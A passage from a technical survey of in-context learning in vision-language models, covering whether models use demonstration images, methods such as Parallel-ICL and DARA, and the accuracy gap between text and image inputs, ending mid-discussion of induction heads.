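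Newer open models vary widely in how they respond to demonstrations. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested 11 of them on simple four-category tasks. Without demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of CIFAR photographs correctly. One correctly labelled example cut this to 43%, and 64 examples cut it to 38%. The model still answered with valid labels, so a broken output format can't be the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96% with eight examples. With made-up words as category names, its accuracy rose from 24% to 61%, which shows that it was learning from the examples.

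Size did not predict which models would fail. The largest of the 11 models, Llama 3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters, fell from 84% to 24%. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% before partly recovering, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon Nova models held steady. The commercial results come from single runs on 24 to 40 images, so they are weak evidence about any particular model.

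The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' biggest gains came on tasks where the models did badly without examples. Rostami's models could already name nearly every picture, so examples could help only a little and could easily distract them. Both studies balanced the labels in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* also does this, so that a model can't gain by learning which answer is common.

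Rostami proposes counting how often the model's answer matches the label of the last demonstration, a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. With four equally common categories, this should happen about a quarter of the time. If the rate climbs well above that as the prompt grows, the model is probably copying the label, and the user should go back to fewer examples.

### Splitting a long prompt

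Even when more examples improve accuracy, the gain may not justify the extra time. Yamaguchi, Chijiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models*, tested how well LLaVA-OV-7B learns tasks from demonstrations. It scored 0% with no examples, 56.9% with 8 and 58.9% with 32, but going from 8 to 32 raised the time per query from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into processing the prompt, which was 85,000 tokens long.

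Parallel-ICL divides the demonstrations into chunks and runs the model on all the chunks at once, each with its own copy of the query. Splitting 32 demonstrations into four chunks of eight cuts the number of token pairs in attention to about a quarter. A clustering algorithm groups demonstrations with similar images and questions so that the chunks differ.

For each chunk k, the model gives every possible next token y a score l_k(y), known as a logit. Parallel-ICL adds these up with weights:

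`l(y) = Σ_k w_k · l_k(y)`

The weights sum to 1 and are larger for chunks that resemble the query. Softmax then turns the sums into probabilities, and the process repeats for the next token. Suppose two chunks have weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first scores "purple" 2 and "circle" 1, and the second scores them 1 and 3. The weighted sums are 1.6 for "purple" and 1.8 for "circle". The model answers "circle" because the second chunk's larger score gap outweighs its lower weight.

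The next table shows accuracy and time per query for three sizes of InternVL3.5, with 32 demonstrations on the same test.

| Parameters | Full prompt | 2 chunks | 4 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 76.6%, 4.4 s | 81.9%, 3.8 s | 80.2%, 3.3 s |
| 14 billion | 83.0%, 6.4 s | 84.3%, 5.4 s | 84.3%, 4.7 s |
| 38 billion | 86.4%, 20.3 s | 87.0%, 17.6 s | 87.4%, 15.3 s |

The time saved is much smaller than the saving in attention, partly because every chunk has to process the query again. With only eight demonstrations, using eight chunks may save no time. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that accuracy rises because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. But the effect depends on the task. With four chunks, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.1% to 80.7% on questions about text in images, but fell from 84.0% to 77.7% on closed-ended questions.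 The InternVL3.5 results are the safest to use because the published full-prompt scores for LLaVA-OV and Qwen2.5-VL are identical on four tests, which looks like a copying error.

Using fewer examples is a strong alternative to this method. Across all benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.6 seconds per query with the full prompt and 5.8 with two chunks. Keeping a varied half of the demonstrations in an ordinary prompt took only 3.8 seconds, and average performance was practically the same as with two chunks, about 2% above the full prompt. Splitting that half into two chunks cut the time to 3.0 seconds with no real change in performance.

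## Whether models use the pictures in the examples

Researchers test whether a model uses the demonstration images by removing them and keeping the questions and answers. If accuracy falls, the images mattered in some way. If it doesn't, either the model ignored the images or the task didn't require them, and researchers can't tell which from this test alone.

Deleting an image also changes the layout of the prompt, which can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to what the picture showed. Replacing the image avoids this by keeping the layout. A blank image, like the black ones that dos Santos and colleagues used, removes the content, while an image taken from another example replaces it with content that doesn't fit the answer.

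### The precedent in text

The idea comes from an experiment on language models. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) kept the texts of the demonstrations but replaced their labels with random ones. The experiment used 16 demonstrations and covered 26 datasets and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

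On a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these labels, the model GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes hurt performance more. Models that had to produce the label themselves lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words, and most models lost 3 to 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition. They later showed, using abstract labels, that large models can learn the pairing of inputs and labels when they can't do a task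 any other way. Most of the tasks Min and colleagues tested could be done without learning that pairing.

### Deleting the images

Chen, Han and colleagues ran the same kind of test on VLMs in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023). The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter versions of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations. VQAv2 scores are percentages, and COCO scores are CIDEr, a measure for captions.

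| Model and task | All images present | Demonstration images deleted | Demonstration images blank | Query image deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 38.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 4.9 |
| IDEFICS, VQAv2 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 39.7 |
| IDEFICS, COCO | 103.0 | 85.8 | 95.5 | 3.1 |

OpenFlamingo performed almost as well without the demonstration images. Both models needed the query image, though they still scored close to 40% on VQAv2 without it, which shows that a model can guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

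IDEFICS captioning is the exception. In Chen and colleagues' tests with four demonstrations, its score fell from 97.5 to 67.8 when they deleted the images, but only to 88.8 when they replaced them with blank ones. Most of the drop from deleting the images therefore came from the unfamiliar layout, as it probably did for Idefics2 in dos Santos and colleagues' tests. The remaining 9 points suggest that IDEFICS made some use of the pictures.

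Changes to the text lowered accuracy much more. With random questions in the demonstrations, OpenFlamingo's VQAv2 score fell from 53.6% to 41.5% with four examples and from 52.7% to 20.0% with 32. With random words as answers, it fell almost to zero. But replacing the correct answer with one given to the same question about a different picture, such as "5" instead of "3" for "How many books are there?", lowered the score by only 1 to 2 points. The replacement was still a number, so it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

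The comparison between text and images is not quite fair. Blanking an image only removes information, but replacing an answer with a random word shows the model a useless way to answer. If every example ends in an arbitrary word, a model that answers with one is following the examples. Swapping the images for different ones would be closer to corrupting the answers, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

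Chen and colleagues attribute the small effect of the images to the models' design. Both open models copy Flamingo's cross-attention layers, in which the words of the query can attend only to the query image. When they hid the demonstration images from these layers, the vector from which the model predicts its next word stayed about 90% similar. This restriction can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL doesn't have it, and its VQAv2 score rose from 72.3% to 75.9% when they deleted the images from 16 demonstrations.

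### Swapping the images

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* tests IDEFICS-9B on 12 datasets covering more kinds of task, and includes tests with swapped images. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet involve classifying photographs into 100 and 1,000 categories, respectively. The scores below are for 32 randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Intact demonstrations | Images deleted | Images swapped |
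|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 6.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 17.0 | 25.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| COCO captions | 38.9 | 104.6 | 82.9 | 29.6 |

On VQAv2, text alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The very low score without demonstrations suggests that they helped IDEFICS mostly by showing that answers should be short. On the two classification datasets, text alone raised scores by less than one point, and the whole benefit depended on the images.

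Swapping the demonstration images gives the clearest evidence that models use them. If the images had no effect, IDEFICS would have done as well with the wrong ones as with the right ones, but it did far worse than with no demonstrations at all. When the captions in the prompt didn't match their pictures, it produced the most common phrases in the dataset, as if the examples had shown that a caption need not describe its image. OpenFlamingo scored 16.1% on ImageNet with intact demonstrations, 16.4% with the images deleted and 5.2% with them swapped, so the deletion test alone would have suggested that the images had no effect.

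Both studies are usually cited for the claim that images in the demonstrations have little or no influence. In these 2023 models, that claim therefore holds for question answering but not for naming what is in a picture, and for captioning it depends on the model.

### Retrieval and the majority vote

Retrieving demonstrations by image similarity, or RICES, often raises scores, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the demonstrations' images. Chen and colleagues retrieved demonstrations this way and then deleted their images. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, OpenFlamingo scored 43.0% with 32 random demonstrations, 46.2% with retrieved ones and 46.7% with retrieved ones without their images. Similar images come with useful text, so the benefit came from using the images to select the demonstrations. This suggested that a better method would be to shortlist examples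 by image similarity and then pick the ones with the most similar text. On the visual reasoning benchmark GQA, OpenFlamingo scored 40.7% with four demonstrations chosen this way, compared with 36.9% for image similarity alone.

If retrieval mostly supplies good answers, the VLM may add little to them. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* tests this by taking the retrieved demonstrations and letting their answers vote, without running the VLM at all:

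`answer = argmax_R Σ_{i: R_i = R} e^(S_i)`

R_i is the answer in demonstration i, and S_i is the CLIP similarity between that demonstration and the query. For each candidate answer R, the formula sums e^(S_i) over the demonstrations with that answer, then selects the answer with the largest total.

Suppose the query is a photograph of a wolf, and the four retrieved photographs have these labels:

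| Label | S_i | e^(S_i) |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.90 | 2.46 |
| Wolf | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Wolf | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Fox | 0.60 | 1.82 |

"Wolf" gets 2.34 + 2.23 = 4.57 and wins, although the husky is the closest single match. The weights have little effect because they grow only from 1 to 2.7 as similarity rises from 0 to a perfect 1, and retrieved images usually have similar values. The method therefore comes close to counting labels.

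The next table compares the vote with IDEFICS-9B for 16 demonstrations. Rendered SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews turned into images, and VizWiz contains questions from visually impaired people.

| Dataset | IDEFICS, random examples | IDEFICS, retrieved examples | Vote over retrieved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 52.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
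| Rendered SST-2 | 57.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| VizWiz | 29.7 | 34.2 | 43.6 |
| VQAv2 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 43.1 |
| COCO captions | 103.7 | 106.4 | 59.0 |

On the four classification datasets, a 9-billion-parameter VLM scored at most one point higher than the vote and sometimes several points lower. The model was clearly better at captioning and most question answering, where the right answer often isn't in the prompt, so a vote can't produce it. But retrieval didn't help the model much on those tasks.

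A similar score doesn't prove that the model was counting labels, so *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* also tests retrieval that picks equal numbers of examples for each label, which makes any count a tie. With 16 examples, balancing the labels lowered IDEFICS's score from 63.4% to 58.3% on Hateful Memes and from 82.8% to 77.3% on Rendered SST-2. The model still did clearly better than with random examples, so counting can't explain all of the gain from retrieval.

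Copying may explain some of the rest, because the most similar example still came last in these prompts. With ordinary retrieval, IDEFICS repeated the last example's answer word for word on 12% of questions, excluding those with yes or no answers. Putting the most similar example first instead of last lowered its score on Rendered SST-2 from 82.8% to 67.7%. The order mattered much less on most other datasets, in line with Qin and colleagues' results.

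The pairing of images and answers mattered a lot with random examples but hardly at all with retrieved ones. On CIFAR-100, swapping the images lowered the score from 75.7% to 72.1%, while random labels lowered it to 2.1%. When most of the labels in the prompt are already right for the query, a model can usually answer correctly without matching each label to its picture.

These results are for open models from 2023. The newer VLM in *TaskVICL*'s comparison beat the vote only narrowly, although it uses much more compute.

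### Tasks that can't do without the pictures

Shuo Chen, the first author of the 2023 study, returned to the question with several of the same colleagues in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the standard benchmarks are poorly suited to answering it. They first repeated the removal test on Qwen2-VL, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 78.6% on VQAv2 with no demonstrations, 78.7% with four text-only ones and 79.1% with four complete ones. If demonstrations of any kind make so little difference, the test can't show which part of them the model uses.

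They then built TrueMICL, a set of 860 examples meant to be unsolvable without the demonstration images. The pictures themselves are simple, so that a failure is less likely to come from poor eyesight. The seven tasks are:

- **Operator Induction**: work out whether to add, subtract or multiply the numbers in an image.
- **Clock Math**: do the same with the two numbers that a clock's hands point to.
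- **Outlier Detection**: name the odd colour or the odd shape, as in the puzzle with the blue circles.
- **CLEVR Count**: count the objects that have a certain colour or shape.
- **Sudoku**: fill in a missing number.
- **Palindrome**: complete a number that reads the same in both directions.
- **Character Classification**: recognise film characters, from images newer than the model, under invented names.

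In Clock Math, a demonstration might show a clock with its hands pointing to 3 and 4 and give the answer 12. The question asks only for the result of an expression, so a model can tell from the text that the answer is a number, but it needs both the clock face and the 12 to tell that the numbers should be multiplied.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. All demonstrations were random, and there were four per query.

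| Model | No demonstrations | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
| Idefics3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 |

Adding the images to the demonstrations raised Qwen2-VL's score by 36.7 points, compared with 0.4 on VQAv2. An unfamiliar layout probably doesn't explain the difference, since text-only demonstrations did slightly better than none on every task. So at least one widely available model does use the pictures in its examples, though this was barely detectable on the most popular benchmark. We can therefore infer less from the 2023 question-answering results, because those models may have been unable to use the pictures, or the questions may not have required them. Running OpenFlamingo or the original IDEFICS on TrueMICL might have settled the matter, but Chen and colleagues ran neither.

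The Sudoku task breaks the dataset's own rule, since Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the puzzles with no demonstrations, presumably because it had learned the game in training. Without Sudoku, its averages are 27.8%, 32.8% and 75.1%, which slightly strengthens the case that it uses the images.

The evidence that models use the images is weaker for Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision than for Qwen2-VL. Sudoku and Character Classification accounted for three quarters of Idefics3's gain from the images. Its score rose only from 28.7% to 29.3% on Palindrome and from 23.0% to 25.0% on CLEVR Count. Phi-3.5-Vision gained more from the images on most tasks, but it scored only 14.3% on Operator Induction, compared with 67.3% for Qwen2-VL. Even Qwen2-VL gained little on Clock Math, scoring 27.7% with text only and 31.0% with images. These low scores don't show whether a model ignored the demonstration images, misread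 them, or read them correctly but didn't find the rule.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, can do the tasks. With four demonstrations, it scored between 87% and 100% on the six tasks Chen and colleagues gave it. On Operator Induction, its score rose from 8% without demonstrations to 100% with four. They did not test it with text-only demonstrations, but it's hard to see how the text alone could have revealed the operator. In a small study, 20 people also generally failed without the demonstrations and improved with them.

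### Turning up the attention to images

Chen and colleagues suspect that the weaker results come from too little attention to the images, and they propose a remedy called Dynamic Attention Reallocation (DARA). In attention, the model first gives each token a score, and softmax then turns the scores into weights. DARA multiplies the scores of visual tokens by a learned factor before the softmax step:

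`S' = S · diag(f)`

`O = softmax(S') · V`

S is the table of scores, with one column for each token that can be attended to, and S' is the table after scaling. The vector f holds one factor per column. V contains the information from each token, and O is the output.

The published description of f mistakenly gives visual tokens non-zero entries and all other tokens zeros. This would multiply every text token's score by zero. Softmax turns a score of zero into e^0 = 1 before dividing by the total, so all text tokens would get the same weight, and an important word would count no more than a comma. In the explanation of the pseudocode, only the image columns are scaled, and in the appendix, every factor starts at 1. The entries for text tokens must therefore be 1, which leaves their scores unchanged.

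Each attention head in the language model's first layer has one factor per image, shared by all of that image's tokens. With four demonstration images, one query image and 32 heads, there are 5 × 32 = 160 factors. Qwen2-VL has 140. Training adjusts only these factors, using 30 examples per task.

Multiplying a visual token's score by a factor above 1 doesn't guarantee it more attention. Suppose a text token and a visual token both have a score of 1, so each gets half the weight. A factor of 1.32, one of the values Qwen2-VL learned, raises the visual token's score to 1.32 and its share to 58%. If both scores were −1, the same factor would lower the visual token's score to −1.32 and its share to 42%. In practice, the images' share of attention rose from 28% to 46.7%.

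Accuracy also rose. The table compares DARA with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Chen and colleagues restricted LoRA to a few thousand parameters in the same layer to make the comparison fairer.

| Model | Four random demonstrations | With restricted LoRA | With DARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 77.7 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| Idefics3 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.6 | 48.7 | 52.8 |

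LoRA is the better baseline because it also trained on examples of each task, while the plain model had only its four demonstrations. DARA beats LoRA by about 3 to 4 points. Some of the improvement carries over to tasks DARA wasn't trained on, which suggests that the factors do more than memorise one task. For instance, Qwen2-VL's score on CLEVR Count rose from 86.0% to 89.3% with factors trained on Operator Induction.

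But too little attention to images is evidently not the main thing holding back the weaker models. On Operator Induction, DARA, which gives images a larger share of attention, raised Idefics3 from 16.0% to 21.3% and Phi-3.5-Vision from 14.3% to 17.3%. Unrestricted LoRA, with millions of parameters, raised them to 67.7% and 65.3%, respectively.

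## The same problem shown as text and as images

When a VLM can't find an unknown operator from pictures of sums, it may have misread the numbers or failed to work out the rule. Giving it the same problem in words helps to separate these explanations. If it succeeds with words, it is able to work out the rule, so the trouble lies in how it handles the images. Researchers call the difference in accuracy the modality gap:

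`gap = T − I`

T is accuracy with text inputs, and I is accuracy with image inputs. A gap of 20 means the model scores 20 points lower with images than with text.

A comparison of text and images is fair only if both versions pose the same problem. If a model learns to sort film reviews from eight examples but can't learn to name birds from eight photographs, naming birds may be the harder task. A matched pair keeps the rule, the demonstrations, their order, the query and the right answer the same, and changes only whether the inputs are text or images.

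Earlier benchmarks offered few such pairs. In *VL-ICL Bench*, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) built ten tasks on which demonstrations should matter. On the usual question-answering and captioning tasks, they found that the benefit of demonstrations almost disappeared once a language model judged the answers by meaning instead of exact wording. On their own task of finding an unknown operator, GPT-4V scored 24% without demonstrations and 92% at its best.

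Zong and colleagues wrote text versions of some tasks but directly compared text with images on only three: counting certain objects and two forms of the operator task. With text, accuracy rose faster and more steadily as they added demonstrations. They attribute this to the model having less to perceive and to the prompt being much shorter. A limited context window can't be the whole explanation, because extending it from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in two models often made little difference. In the counting task, the text also listed every object with its colour and shape, so the model didn't have to find them.

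### Thirty-eight tasks in two forms

Wang and Li built matched versions of one kind of problem, their odd-one-out puzzle. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 tasks. Each input is a sequence of shapes drawn from a set of 12. A program generates the sequence, applies the task's rule to get the answer, and then presents the input as a list of names or as a picture. The answers are text in both versions. If the rule is to return the second of five shapes, the answer to "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it.

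The tasks form four families:

- **Selection** (7 tasks): return the shape at a certain position, or the most frequent shape.
- **Relation** (10 tasks): answer "foo" if two shapes match or the number of shapes is even, and "bar" otherwise.
- **Aggregation** (2 tasks): count all the shapes or the distinct ones.
- **Transformation** (19 tasks): rewrite the sequence, for example by reversing it, swapping two neighbours or merging adjacent duplicates.

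Xue and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 models and three Gemma 4 models, ranging from about 4 to 35 billion parameters. All six did better with text than with images at every number of demonstrations. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Text | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 15.3 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 31.5 | 16.5 |
| 16 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 19.6 |

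More demonstrations raised scores on both text and images, but raised text scores more, so the average gap grew. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's gap instead shrank from 26 points with two demonstrations to 12 with 16, as its image score rose from 5% to 37%. At 16 demonstrations, the gap ranged from 12 to 29 points across the six models. Gemma 4-31B had the best text score, 68%, but did slightly worse on images than Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 61% on text.

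These figures may still change slightly because, for 17 of the tasks, Xue and colleagues had so far run only one text style and one colour palette instead of the planned four of each.

The averages also hide large differences between the families, here with 16 demonstrations:

| Family | Text | Images | Gap | Range of the gap across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 75.6 | 43.9 | 31.7 | 17.5 to 49.4 |
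| Relation | 63.1 | 61.0 | 2.1 | −0.8 to 4.3 |
| Aggregation | 82.8 | 66.8 | 16.0 | 1.6 to 26.4 |
| Transformation | 36.8 | 12.1 | 24.7 | 13.2 to 41.4 |

On seven of the ten Relation tasks, models scored close to 50% with both text and images, which is what guessing between two answers would give, so these scores don't show that models handle relations equally well in both forms. The other three tasks ask whether the first and last shapes match, and the high scores there may be just as uninformative. With sequences of seven shapes, three of the six models scored exactly 88.0% on images, and with five shapes the same three all scored exactly 88.7%. The most likely explanation is that they answered "bar", meaning "different", every time, which is usually right because two shapes picked at random from 12 seldom match.

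Misreading the shapes explains only part of the gap on the other families. Reversing a sequence of seven shapes requires naming all seven correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B did this for 93% of the image sequences. But when the rule was to swap the last two of seven shapes, it scored 99% with text and 0% with images. Gemma 4-31B reversed 87% of the image sequences correctly, but scored 95% with text and 0% with images on the swap. Both tasks require the same seven names in a different order, so these models could evidently read the images but failed to find or apply the rule.

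### Three aids and their combinations

Xue and colleagues then tried to close the gap without any training. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and five tasks: finding the most frequent of 11 shapes, merging duplicates, reversing seven shapes, rotating seven shapes by two places, and returning the second of five. They picked these tasks because their gaps were large, so the results don't describe all 38. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and they tried three aids:

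- **Instruction**: a sentence telling the model to learn the task from the demonstrations and to reply with only the answer. It doesn't reveal the rule.
- **Thinking**: the model's built-in mode for writing out its reasoning before it answers.
- **Captions**: the correct list of shape names after every image, including the query image.

Adding the aids in this order raises GPT-5.4's accuracy on images from 59.4% to 73.6%, then 99.0%, then 100%. Qwen's accuracy first falls from 38.2% to 34.2%, then rises to 61.8% and 97.0%. The full set of combinations is more informative.

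| Other aids | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | GPT-5.4, images with captions | Qwen, text | Qwen, images | Qwen, images with captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 |
| Instruction | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 72.4 |
| Thinking | 70.8 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 26.6 | 80.8 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 61.8 | 97.0 |

How much an aid seems to contribute depends on what the prompt already contains. When the instruction is added first, it appears to raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on images by 14 points, and thinking then adds 25. If thinking had come first, it would have added 39 points and the instruction less than half a point. Thinking lowered Qwen's accuracy on images by 12 points when it was the only aid, but raised it by 28 when the instruction was already there. The instruction alone lowered it by 4 points, but each score rests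 on 500 answers, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

The gap can also shrink because accuracy on text falls. With thinking as the only aid, GPT-5.4 scored 28 points higher on images than on text, partly because its text accuracy fell from 99% to 52% on merging duplicates and from 100% to 65% on reversing. Adding the instruction raised both to 100%. Xue and colleagues don't explain the drop. Since only exact answers count, the instruction may help partly by telling the model to reply with only the answer.

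With thinking and no captions, GPT-5.4 almost solved the five tasks from the images. The evidence that Qwen can learn from images is weaker, because its best score without captions was 61.8%. Qwen reached 97.0% with captions, but those prompts contain the entire text version of the problem. That score shows that the images did little harm when the text was also present, not that Qwen learned from them.

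Users rarely have perfect captions, but a model can write its own. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses this as a control on problems shown as images of text. The model first copies out the text, then reasons over its copy, which separates errors in reading from errors in reasoning. The paper finds that models reason worse directly from the image, and suggests that visual input fails to engage an ability that they use when the same content is in words. Training may help. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on image versions of problems, paired with the reasoning it wrote for the text versions. Its accuracy on images rose to match or exceed its accuracy on text.

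### When the model already knows the rule

To solve one of these tasks from images, a model has to recognise the shapes, keep 17 pictures apart, find the rule and apply it. Xue and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt to see how much of the gap comes from finding it. They used the same five tasks and two models, with thinking switched off. One version of the prompt also contained the 16 demonstration inputs without their answers, and another contained the complete demonstrations.

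| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen, text | Qwen, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and query | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| Rule, 16 inputs without answers, query | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| Rule, 16 full demonstrations, query | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| 16 full demonstrations and query, no rule | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

When the prompt contained only the rule and the query, with no examples to learn from, GPT-5.4 still scored 19 points lower on images than on text, and Qwen scored 52 points lower. Part of the modality gap therefore does not come from in-context learning. Thinking reduced the gap in this setting to 6 points for GPT-5.4 but only to 43 for Qwen.

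Adding 16 images without answers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy at rotating the sequence from 83% to 38%, although it had the rule and the extra images were irrelevant to the query. Adding the same inputs as text did not lower its accuracy. Qwen had no such drop, and its accuracy on images rose by 9 points on average, mostly because it got better at reversing.

Adding the answers helped both models, which now did much better than with no demonstrations. The reason isn't obvious, since they already knew the rule. Xue and colleagues suggest that the answers help the model connect each input with its result, or confirm the rule. The answers may also help by showing which shape names to use. The text version supplies these names, but a model that sees only a picture has to guess whether the expected word is, say, "oval" or "ellipse", and the scoring makes no allowance for synonyms except accepting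 "diamond" for "rhombus". Some of the 19-point gap without demonstrations may therefore reflect wording instead of vision.

Accuracy was lower in both forms without the rule. GPT-5.4's gap in ordinary in-context learning is only 8.4 points, so we can't treat the 19 points as the part of the gap due to perception and attribute the rest to learning. Rotation shows how the gap can be smaller without the rule. With the rule and no demonstrations, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on text and 83% on images. With demonstrations and no rule, it scored 13% and 19%. It couldn't find the rule in either form, so its accuracy on text was already too low for images to reduce it much. The controls show that several difficulties contribute to the gap, but we can't add their effects together.

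### Other problems and newer models

The gaps are much larger when the answer itself is easier to write from text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the model must make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were tables of numbers and 5.6% when they were images. When it could also write and run Python code, it solved 75.6% with tables and 29.2% with images.

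In both versions, the model had to give its answer as a table of numbers. With text it could work from the numbers in the prompt, but with images it had to reconstruct the grid first, and models often got the size wrong. Beger and colleagues therefore also asked for the rule in words. On images, with Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it understood more of them than it solved. On text, its accuracy overstated its understanding. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or was wrong, compared with about 7% for people. Some of these rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours. The difference in accuracy thus exaggerates how much better o3 understood the puzzles in text.

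For everyday images, the best matched evidence comes from questions without a hidden rule. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things. All 42 models tested, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, lost accuracy. The losses ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 points and averaged 19.6. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Hua and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations to the prompt for three models without reasoning training, but this didn't reliably reduce the gap.

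Prompt length did not explain the lower accuracy, since adding blank white images to the original text changed scores by at most one point. Accuracy fell much less with pictures of the written words than with pictures of the things they named, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising what a picture stood for. Some of the loss may be due to unclear pictures. Two people who looked at a sample picked the intended concept from four options about nine times in ten, and with between four and five pictures in an average question, the chance that at least one was unclear would be higher than for a single picture.

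Some models can now easily read text from an image. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 retrieved invented facts equally well from text and from a legible image of the same text. On the broader set of questions in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), rendering the text as an image lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score by only 1.6 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 11.7.

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model with a published test on matched demonstrations. The closest evidence for later models comes from a different kind of task. In *VISTA*, a project unrelated to VISTA-Bench, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a player has to discover by playing. In the benchmark's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 out of 100 when each frame was shown as a grid of numbers and 47.32 when it was shown as an image. In a more elaborate setup that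 let the model look back at earlier frames, it scored 99.00 with images and about as well with grids. A grid took roughly 4,000 tokens, compared with about 308 for an image.

Whether text or images work better therefore depends partly on which form suits the content. Positions in a two-dimensional game are hard to follow in a long string of numbers, while a row of shapes is easy to write as a list. TwinICL's tasks are all easy to write as text, which favours text. We also can't infer from its clean drawings of 12 shapes how large the gap between text and images would be for demonstrations made of photographs or cluttered scenes.

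## What happens inside the network

Matched tests show that some models can read every shape in a picture and still fail to apply a rule that they easily apply to text. Accuracy scores can't show where the failure occurs, so researchers have started to examine the models' internal computation. They mostly look for mechanisms that earlier work found in text-only models.

### Induction heads and the text-only account

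Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which carry out attention side by side with different weights. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again. Two heads in different layers can together predict "Lovelace". The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector of "Lovelace" now records that it followed "Ada". At the second "Ada", the later one, an induction head, attends to the token whose record matches "Ada" and copies it into the prediction:

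`[A][B] ... [A] → [B]`

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are a primary mechanism of in-context learning. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), part of their evidence was that these heads appear in training just as in-context learning improves sharply. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a two-layer network on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

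Demonstrations rarely contain an exact copy of the query, so a model has to match them to the query by meaning. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes how text models do this in three steps. An example of a demonstration is "The plot drags. Label: negative".

1. **Encode**: the colon before the label collects a summary of the review.
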